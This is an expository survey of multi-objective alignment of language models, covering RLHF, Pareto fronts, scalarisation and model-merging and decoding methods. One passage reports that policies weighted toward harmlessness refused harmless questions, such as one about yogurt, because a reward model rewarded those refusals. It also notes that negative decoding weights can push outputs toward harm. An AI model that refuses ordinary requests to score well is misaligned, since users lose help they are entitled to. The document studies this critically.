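# Utility-conditioned and distributional Pareto-optimal alignment of language models

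## What does it mean to align a language model to several objectives at once?

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Aligning it means adjusting its parameters until its responses fit what people want. But people want different things. A pharmacist asking about maximum doses wants a complete answer, while the operator of a homework chatbot for children would probably give up some usefulness for more caution. Multi-objective methods try to serve both, either with several models or with one model that users can adjust.

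### Training on a single reward

Most alignment work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The user's input is the prompt $x$ and the model's output is the response $y$. Researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to assign each response a score $r(x,y)$. Training then pushes the policy to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence:

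$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

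*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at every token for a reason similar to the second.

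Scores are usually derived from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Scorers of different kinds can also differ in spread. This is harmless with one reward, but several rewards have to be put on a common scale. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) rescaled each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

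*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a classification loss that raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

### From one score to a reward vector

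To combine helpfulness and harmlessness into a single score, someone must decide in advance how much each one counts. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, argue that a single score produces uniform behaviour that misses the variety in human values. The alternative is to score each objective separately. With $K$ objectives and one reward model for each, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}(x,y)=(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y))$.

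Two tasks recur in the experiments. The assistant task uses HH-RLHF, a dataset that Bai, Jones and colleagues introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models and saw two candidate responses at each step. Those on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Yang and colleagues used a version with about 160,000 prompts. The dataset has no humour labels, so researchers add a humour score from a separate classifier.

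The other task is summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million posts down to 123,169 and released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Yang and colleagues used 14,900 posts. On a subset of the comparisons, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so any reward model trained on such labels is fitted to judgements on which people disagree fairly often.

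In practice the reward models define the objectives, so "helpful" means whatever the helpfulness scorer rates highly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) used the following scorers, which are close to standard for these tasks.

| Objective | Task | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Assistant | GPT-2 large reward model, from the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF |
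| Helpfulness | Assistant | GPT-2 large reward model, from the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF |
| Humour | Assistant | Classifier with two classes, humorous or not |
| Summary quality | Reddit | GPT-2 reward model, from the human comparisons of summaries |
| Faithfulness | Reddit | BART classifier that penalises content the post does not support |

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the policy in most of the experiments is Llama 2 7B, from 2023, which Lee and colleagues still used in 2026. The scorers are also crude. The humour classifier favours short, casual replies over long explanations, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a reply is funny.

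Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their name for a reward model) trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this, and larger preference models were better at handling both kinds at once. A good part of the failure therefore came from the training data. The objectives still conflict for the reward models researchers actually use, which mostly learn from one kind of comparison each.

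Lee and colleagues took responses from a model trained for neither objective and counted how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, where 50% would be chance. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness and helpfulness models gave the same order for 26.0% of pairs, and the humour and helpfulness models for 38.3%. On the Reddit task, the figure for summary quality and faithfulness was 43.6%. There is therefore a real trade-off between scores on HH-RLHF but only a slight one on the Reddit task, so the Reddit task is a weak test of whether a method can control trade-offs.

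Another defect of the harmlessness scorer for HH-RLHF is that it can reward refusals of harmless questions. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained to weight harmlessness heavily refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored those refusals highly, but a second harmlessness scorer, not used in training, penalised them. They therefore regard BeaverTails, a similar dataset with prompts that are actually harmful, as the cleaner comparison. Some of the reported progress on HH-RLHF may come from refusing harmless questions.

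### Comparing trade-offs

Score vectors can be compared using Pareto dominance. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose policy A has average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.8, 0.3), B has (0.5, 0.6) and C has (0.4, 0.5). B dominates C because it scores higher on both objectives. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more helpful and B is more harmless.

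The Pareto front consists of the policies whose expected reward vectors no other available policy dominates, here A and B. If somebody trained a policy that scored (0.8, 0.6), it would dominate both, and the front would shrink to that one point. The fronts that experimenters plot are empirical, because they show the best policies trained so far, and a better method can push them outwards.

To compare whole fronts, researchers often use the hypervolume, which is the area (or volume, with more objectives) between the set of reward points and a fixed reference point. Take the origin as the reference. A covers a rectangle of $0.8\times0.3=0.24$, B covers $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, and the two rectangles overlap in $0.5\times0.3=0.15$. The hypervolume of the pair is

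$$0.24+0.30-0.15=0.39.$$

C adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside B's.

The choice of reference point can change whether A or B has the larger hypervolume. Measured from the origin, B alone scores 0.30 and A alone scores 0.24. Measured from (0.4, 0), A scores $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ and B scores $0.1\times0.6=0.06$. Lee and colleagues place the reference slightly below the worst score that any compared method obtained on each objective, so it depends on which methods they compare. Hypervolumes from different papers are comparable only if the papers share a reference point and a reward scale.

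### Stating a trade-off

A user still has to pick one of the options on a front. This preference is usually expressed as a vector $\mathbf{w}=(w_1,\dots,w_K)$ of non-negative weights that sum to one, where $w_k$ is how much objective $k$ matters to that user. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), like Yang and colleagues before it, combines this vector with the reward vector in a weighted sum, $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}=\sum_k w_k r_k$, a method called linear scalarisation. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)$ makes the RLHF objective multi-objective and leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

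With weights (0.7, 0.3), A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.53, so this user should get A. A user with weights (0.3, 0.7) should get B, which scores 0.57 to A's 0.45. At equal weights, both score 0.55. C scores 0.1 less than B whatever the weights, because it is 0.1 worse on both objectives.

Utility functions can express a wider range of preferences than weights can. A utility function maps a reward vector to a single number that does not fall when any objective improves. The weighted sum is the simplest example. Another is the minimum of the scores, which suits a user who cares only about a response's lowest score. A and B tie under equal weights, but the minimum gives A 0.3, B 0.5 and C 0.4, so this user prefers B to A and would even choose the dominated policy C over A. B still beats C, because a utility function cannot rank a dominated outcome above the one that dominates it. *UC-MOA* (Cheng,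 Cai and colleagues, 2025) builds a collection of non-linear utility functions and tells the language model which one to follow by its index.

Researchers can also avoid setting an exchange rate between objectives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the view that human objectives come with "no natural scalarization", and maximises one objective while holding the others above minimum levels, which someone still has to choose.

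A conditioned policy takes the desired trade-off as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. When that input is a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, the policy is written $\pi(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})$. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a BeaverTails prompt that asks which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, their model listed deer, ducks, elk and other game. With equal weights, it gave a list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

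Steerability is how reliably a change in the stated trade-off produces the matching change in behaviour. Hypervolume does not measure it. If a conditioned model behaves like A when the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and like B when they are (0.2, 0.8), the two users' weighted scores are 0.70 and 0.58, averaging 0.64. If the behaviours are swapped, so that each user gets what the other wanted, the average falls to 0.46, but the hypervolume stays at 0.39 because the set of points is the same. Lee and colleagues report this kind of average, under the name "inner product", alongside the hypervolume for their experiments.

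The word "preference" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a pairwise label, which records which of two responses somebody chose, or a preference vector, which lists the weights a user gives to the objectives. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) uses both meanings. Its training data contain a zero-or-one label for each objective on each pair of responses, and its users' preferences are weights. The "preference" in direct preference optimisation is the pairwise label, and the method in its original form does not use a user's weights.

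### Three ways to serve different users

A single policy on the Pareto front won't suit every user, because users want different compromises between the objectives. He and Maghsudi's method, for example, seeks one compromise at which no small change to the parameters would improve every objective. Serving users who want a different compromise requires a way to move along the front, and researchers have tried three.

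One approach is to train a separate model for every preference vector. Because each model gets its own training run, this approach is a natural baseline for the others, but the compute it needs rises quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 preference vectors for two objectives and 66 for three.

Another approach is to train one expert model per objective and combine the experts on demand. Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, averages the experts' parameters in the proportions given by the preference vector. Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, mixes their next-token probabilities, so every expert has to run at every step. Training takes far less compute this way, but no training run optimises the intermediate trade-offs.

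The remaining approach is to train a single conditioned model across many trade-offs. Only one model has to be stored and run, but it is still unclear whether one set of parameters can serve every user about as well as a dedicated model would. On two objectives from BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues reported 101.94 GPU hours for eleven separate models, 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 8.95 for their own conditioned model.

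These approaches also differ in which trade-offs they can reach. Training on a weighted sum limits all of them to some degree, because some fronts contain points that no weighted sum can pick out. The front also records only averages, so it does not distinguish a policy that scores (0.5, 0.6) on every response from one that scores (1.0, 0.2) on half its responses and (0.0, 1.0) on the rest. A user who cares about the weaker score of each response gets 0.5 from the first policy and an average of 0.1 from the second. Telling them apart requires comparing whole distributions. Stochastic dominance does this by testing whether one distribution is at least as good as another under every non-decreasing utility function. A comparison of these methods therefore has to cover both which trade-offs each can reach and in what sense the policies it finds are optimal.

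## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum of rewards reach?

If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises a weighted sum of expected rewards is Pareto-optimal. Write $J_k(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on objective $k$, and $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ for the vector of all $K$ of them. Suppose $\pi$ maximises $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}$ and another policy $\pi'$ dominates it. Then

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi')-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\big(J_k(\pi')-J_k(\pi)\big)>0,$$

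because no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive. That contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ was a maximiser.

The argument fails when a weight is zero, because $\pi'$ may be better only on the objective with that weight. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one option that scores (0.8, 0.2) and another that scores (0.8, 0.7). With weights of (1, 0), both have a weighted sum of 0.8, although the second dominates the first. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with a zero weight is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no policy beats it on every objective at once. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness could therefore get a model that is more harmful than it needs to be. Putting even 1% of the weight on harmlessness breaks the tie in favour of the less harmful model.

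### Points that no weights pick out

The converse is false, because some points on the front do not maximise any weighted sum. Points that do are called supported. Take policies A and B from before, with average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), and add a policy D that scores (0.6, 0.4). Neither A nor B dominates D, so D is on the front. But D has a higher weighted score than A only if the weight on helpfulness is below 1/3, and a higher one than B only if that weight is above 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so D is unsupported.

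All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line (a hyperplane if there are more objectives), and the weights set its slope. Maximising the score means sliding the line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the set of attainable points. D lies in a dent below the segment from A to B, so the line never stops at D, whatever the weights.

Researchers often criticise weighted sums for this limitation. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, write that linear utility functions cannot be used to learn policies in concave regions of the front. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) repeats the point for DPO-based alignment, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes it for language-model alignment generally, using the geometric argument above. The argument is correct for fronts with concave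 regions, but it doesn't establish whether a language model's front has any.

### What randomising changes

Language models normally sample their responses, so a model can choose at random, with equal probability, whether to answer each prompt as A or as B. Its expected scores are then (0.65, 0.45), which beat D on both objectives, so D is no longer on the front.

The same trick works for any two policies. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities:

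$$J_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_k(x,y)\Big].$$

Mixing two policies in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ therefore mixes their expected reward vectors in the same proportions. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the attainable vectors form a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Every boundary point of a convex set has a hyperplane through it with the whole set on one side. At a Pareto-optimal point, at least one such hyperplane has non-negative weights, so every point on the front is supported.

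Qiu and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result for finite decision problems. The attainable vectors form a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners), and a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. The result applies to a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on the length of prompts and responses.

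*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) already observed that the full Pareto front is needed only when policies must be deterministic and the utility function may be non-linear. Otherwise, the supported policies and their mixtures are enough. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best policy under any strictly increasing utility of the expected scores is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies. These results concern averages, but each response still comes from either A or B, which matters to a user whose utility applies to each outcome.

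The KL penalty doesn't bring the dents back. Subtract it from each objective to get

$$J_k^{\beta}(\pi)=J_k(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Because the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of these penalised objectives is the multi-objective RLHF objective. The KL divergence is strictly convex in the policy's probabilities, so each penalised objective is strictly concave, which means a mixture of two different policies scores higher than the average of their two scores. The front therefore bulges outwards, and all of it is supported. Each weight vector also has a single maximiser. This maximiser is Pareto-optimal even if some weights are zero, because any policy that dominated it would also maximise the weighted sum.

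Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) reach the same conclusion in *SURF* for problems with many steps. In these problems, the penalised objective is strongly concave in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, provided that the policy visits every state often enough. The objective is generally not concave in the policy itself.

However, these policies are optimal for penalised scores, and a policy further from the reference model can usually beat them on raw reward. If the weights are positive, they are still Pareto-optimal on raw reward among policies at least as close to the reference model.

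### Where the guarantee fails

The proofs assume that any distribution over responses is available and that training finds the best one.

The clearest exception is a finite set of deterministic options. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested multi-objective reinforcement learning in small discrete environments, using eleven weight settings. Solutions in the non-convex parts of the front were hard to find with a weighted sum, as the theory predicts. A language model that always picks the most likely next token is also deterministic, but its scores are averages over many prompts, and it could answer as A on half of them and as B on the rest. Over thousands of prompts, its scores would be close to those from the coin toss, so any dents in the front caused by determinism are probably small.

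A search over software designs can't use this workaround, because someone has to pick one design. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searches over agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and manages its work, and avoids weighted sums for this reason. But the issue hardly arose there. On one benchmark, the Pareto front contained two harnesses in the early generations, and by the last generation a single harness was best on both objectives.

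Limited capacity is a more serious problem for language models. A network of fixed size can't represent every distribution, and the mixture of two networks' outputs may be one that no single network of that size can produce, so the attainable vectors need not form a convex set. *Dynamic Reward Weighting* instead argues that the front is non-convex because the mapping from parameters to objectives is highly non-convex. A non-convex mapping isn't sufficient, since the problems that Jiang and colleagues study are also non-convex in the policy, yet every point on their fronts is supported. An operator who can store two models can also restore convexity by choosing between them at random for each response, so limited capacity creates unsupported points only if the operator uses a single network.

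The most common failure is probably that training does not find a maximiser, and the theorem describes only maximisers. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studies training on combined rewards and describes a persistent failure in which some objectives improve at the expense of others. *MGDA-Decoupled* cites work from 2020 in which optimising a sum of objectives stalled far from the front, even where one solution was best for all of them. A gap in a plotted front may therefore come from the optimiser, in which case changing how rewards are combined would not necessarily close it.

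### The Tchebycheff alternative

The usual remedy for dents is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Qiu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{TCH}_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi)=\max_k\; w_k\big(J_k^{*}+\iota-J_k(\pi)\big),$$

where $J_k^{*}$ is the best attainable score on objective $k$ alone and $\iota$ is a small positive constant. Training minimises this quantity. With only A, B and D available, the ideal point is (0.8, 0.6). Ignoring $\iota$, equal weights give A and B a value of 0.15 each and D a value of 0.10, so D wins. Positive weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy in this way, whether or not the front has dents. They can also return policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal, unless the minimiser is unique.

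The method is useful even when the front has no dents. Suppose one option scores (0.8, 0.2), another scores (0.2, 0.8), and the policy may mix them. At equal weights, every mixture has a weighted sum of 0.5, and at any other weights, one of the two options has the highest sum. Every point on this front is therefore supported, but a user can't select a particular mixture by choosing weights for the sum. Under the Tchebycheff rule, a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets the first option 60% of the time.

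The Tchebycheff rule is harder to train with, however, because its maximum isn't smooth and it requires knowing the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for conditioned policies outside language modelling, had to estimate that point during training. A smoothed version of the rule gave the most reliable hypervolume there on highly non-convex fronts. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was less successful with other non-linear rules in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. One rule added a bonus for closing the gap to a reference point, but the bonus depended only on the current state, so it was the same for every action and gave the policy no reason to prefer one. Computing the bonus from observed returns fixed this but made training too noisy.

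### The optimum for fixed weights

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given weight vector has a closed form:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)}.$$

$Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x).$$

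Substituting this into the penalised objective for a prompt $x$ turns it into

$$\beta\log Z_{\mathbf{w}}(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$.

The exponential makes behaviour very sensitive to the weights when $\beta$ is small. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and that their reward vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If $w$ is the weight on the first objective, the optimal policy gives the first response with probability

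$$\sigma\big((2w-1)/\beta\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

| Weight on the first objective | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | more than 0.99 | 0.73 |

The weight on an objective can differ greatly from the share of responses that serve it. At $\beta=0.1$, moving the weight on the first objective from 0.5 to 0.6 makes nearly nine in ten responses serve that objective. Of the eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 keep the probability of such a response between 5% and 95%. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes this probability change more gradually with the weight but also narrows its range, so even with all the weight on the first objective, the model gives the other response 27% of the time.

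Jiang and colleagues treat this as a problem of speed. As the weight changes at a steady rate, the solution moves along the front faster in some places than in others. In the example, the expected rewards change about 14 times as fast at a weight of 0.5 as at 0.7. They measure distance along the front and choose weights that divide it evenly. In the example, weights of about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555 serve the first objective 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. The front of a real model is unknown, so their method, SURF, alternates between training at the current weights and re-estimating the distances. It does not change the training method itself. In their experiments, which included language-model alignment, SURF covered the front more evenly than the baselines.

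### Multi-objective RLHF

Multi-objective RLHF, which Lee and colleagues trace to papers from 2020 and 2023, trains a separate model for each preference vector, so $N$ vectors require $N$ training runs and $N$ stored models. It assumes that each run gets close to its optimum and that every user's preference is near one of the trained vectors.

The sensitivity described above makes the second assumption demanding. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) quotes an earlier warning that "minor [preference] variations may result in significant changes in the solution", and concludes that the grid of weights has to be fine and that $N$ will be far larger than the number of objectives.

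### Rewarded Soups

In Rewarded Soups, the single-objective experts all start from the same model. If $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of the expert for objective $k$, the merged model is the weighted average

$$\theta(\mathbf{w})=\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k.$$

This requires training and storing $K$ experts, but running the merged model takes no more compute than running one expert. Rame and colleagues also let the developer tune the merging coefficients on held-out examples instead of using the preference vector directly.

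Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. The method depends on linear mode connectivity, the finding that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model often stay close enough for their averages to work. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the corresponding average of the experts' scores, and that the merged models together cover the Pareto front. They support both hypotheses with experiments and prove that they hold approximately for quadratic rewards whose directions of curvature line up.

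In experiments with LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, merged models scored close to separately trained ones. The score was the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better, unlike with the hypervolume defined earlier. The merged models scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for the separately trained models, and 1.176 on Reddit summaries, against 1.186.

Even a quadratic example can go wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, consider a "model" with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

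$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their equal soup is at (2, 0). The optimum for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because $r_2$ is four times as sensitive to $y$ as $r_1$ is. The soup's reward vector is (−2, −5), while the optimum for weights (0.7, 0.3) scores about (−1.96, −4.13), which is higher on both rewards. The soup is therefore not on the Pareto front, even though these two rewards have the aligned curvature that the approximate proof requires.

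### Bone Soups

In Bone Soups, Xie and colleagues keep the averaging but train each expert, which they call a backbone, on a weighted combination of all the rewards, with the most weight on one objective. With two objectives, one backbone might use weights (0.6, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 0.6). In the quadratic example, the average of these two backbones is about (2, −0.58), very near the optimum.

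The merging coefficients have to allow for the backbones' mixed training. Let each backbone put weight $b$ on its main objective and split the rest equally among the others, and put these weight vectors in the columns of a matrix $B$. For a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, the rule is

$$\boldsymbol{\lambda}=B^{-1}\mathbf{w},\qquad \theta(\mathbf{w})=\sum_k\lambda_k\theta_k.$$

A user with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets the first backbone unchanged. A user with weights (1, 0) gets $3\theta_1-2\theta_2$, which is well outside the segment between the two backbones. The method therefore needs a stronger assumption than the soup does, that the parameters behave predictably under extrapolation as well as averaging. Choosing $b=0.8$ reduces the extrapolation, with coefficients of about 1.33 and −0.33 for the second user.

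The method still requires $K$ full training runs, $K$ stored models and a search for $b$. Xie and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training each for 20% of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes, which adds at most 60% to the amount of training. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2 7B, they reported a hypervolume of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. They also moved the merged model further from its starting point, by an amount tuned on validation data, so the backbones may not account for all of the improvement. They used reward models and GPT-4 for all scoring, with no human evaluation.

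### Multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding follows from the closed form. If each expert is optimal for its own reward, then $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Raise each expert's probability to the power $w_k$ and multiply:

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for weights $\mathbf{w}$, up to the normalising constant. So perfect experts for the $K$ single objectives are enough to reconstruct the best policy for every trade-off, with no further training. In the two-response example at $\beta=0.1$, mixing the experts this way with weights (0.6, 0.4) gives the first response its optimal probability of 0.88. Choosing between the experts at random in those proportions would give 0.60.

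Nobody can apply the rule to whole responses, because computing the constant means summing over every possible response. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply it one token at a time instead, choosing the next token $s$ that maximises

$$\prod_k \pi_k(s\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_k},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. This amounts to averaging the scores that the experts assign to each token before those scores become probabilities. The step is an approximation, since the best next token need not begin the best response, and Shi and colleagues list it among their method's limitations.

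The experts must share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) but can differ in size. One experiment combined a 7B model with two 13B models, which averaging parameters can't do. The derivation also assumes the experts were trained with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. For experts that are only close to optimal, Shi and colleagues prove a bound for the whole-response rule. If each expert's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the optimal model's, and the experts and optimal models are all within a KL divergence of $C$ from the reference model, the mixture scores at most $2e^{C}L$ below the optimum on the penalised objective.

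They also prove that averaging parameters has no comparable guarantee, because under a KL penalty the optimal policy may not be any average of the experts. In one of their examples, flipping the sign of the query and key matrices in an attention layer leaves the layer's output unchanged, but an equal average of the flipped and original matrices is zero, so two models that behave identically can have a useless average. Such an extreme case is unlikely when the experts are fine-tuned from a shared starting point. If the experts differ only in a final linear layer, the two methods are equivalent.

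The rule accepts negative weights as long as all the weights sum to one, so anyone who has a harmlessness expert can also use it to make outputs more harmful. When Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness expert and a harmlessness expert with weights (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 for the helpfulness expert alone.

| Method | Combination rule | Training runs | Stored models | Main assumptions |
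|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | Weighted sum of rewards, before training | $N$ | $N$ | Runs reach their optimum; users are near a trained vector |
| Rewarded Soups | $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$ | $K$ | $K$ | Same architecture and starting model; averages of experts stay near the front |
| Bone Soups | $\sum_k\lambda_k\theta_k$ with $\boldsymbol{\lambda}=B^{-1}\mathbf{w}$ | $K$, plus short trials | $K$ | As for Rewarded Soups, and extrapolation also works |
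| Multi-objective decoding | $\prod_k\pi_k^{w_k}$ for each token | $K$ | $K$, all running at every step | Same tokenizer, reference model and $\beta$; near-optimal experts |

Both newer methods sometimes beat multi-objective RLHF in their own experiments. Shi and colleagues report a generally better front on Reddit summaries, though a worse one for harmlessness against humour, and Xie and colleagues report better fronts on two pairs of objectives in a question-answering task. No policy can beat the true maximiser at its own weights, so the RLHF runs may have stopped short of their optimum, or the combined models may have drifted further from the reference model and gained raw reward that the penalty would have cancelled. Shi and colleagues say that they cannot measure the KL divergence of their method directly, and Bone Soups deliberately moves away from its starting model. Fronts plotted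 in raw reward are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

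## How can one model be told which trade-off to make?

To train a conditioned policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w})$ with parameters $\theta$, the developer usually picks a probability distribution $p$ over preference vectors and maximises the weighted reward averaged over that distribution:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)\big],\qquad J_{\mathbf{w}}(\theta)=\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{J}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\big).$$

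Each training step draws a weight vector from $p$, gives it to the model along with a prompt, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the response's score under those weights. Reinforcement learning methods usually keep the KL penalty.

### What the average guarantees

Let $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ be the highest weighted score that any setting of the parameters can reach at $\mathbf{w}$. The training objective can't exceed the average of $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ over $p$. A model that reaches this bound must be optimal at almost every $\mathbf{w}$, because a shortfall on any set of vectors with positive probability would lower the average. So if one setting of the parameters is optimal at every $\mathbf{w}$, perfect training finds such a setting, and the choice of $p$ makes no difference as long as $p$ covers every region of the simplex (the set of all preference vectors).

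The guarantee holds for almost every weight vector, but it doesn't cover a user who cares only about helpfulness, because the exact vector (1, 0) has probability zero under a continuous distribution. Some methods address this by rounding the sampled weights to one decimal place or by sampling the extreme vectors more often.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove a theorem of this kind for their conditioned model, for both weighted sums and the Tchebycheff rule. They assume that the model can reach the maximum for any preference vector and can represent every probability distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but that is doubtful for a model that adapts through a small set of added parameters. The first assumption is also nearly the theorem's conclusion, because it requires a single setting of the parameters to be optimal at every preference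 vector, rather than a different setting for each. Lee and colleagues state this condition explicitly, allowing the model to fall short by up to $\varepsilon$.

A step in the proof for weighted sums also looks doubtful. Zhong and colleagues assume that a random mixture of two policies scores exactly the average of the two policies' scores. This is true for raw reward, and adding a KL penalty doesn't break the argument, but under the DPO objective the mixture can score below the average. The proof therefore doesn't establish that weighted sums of DPO objectives reach the whole Pareto front.

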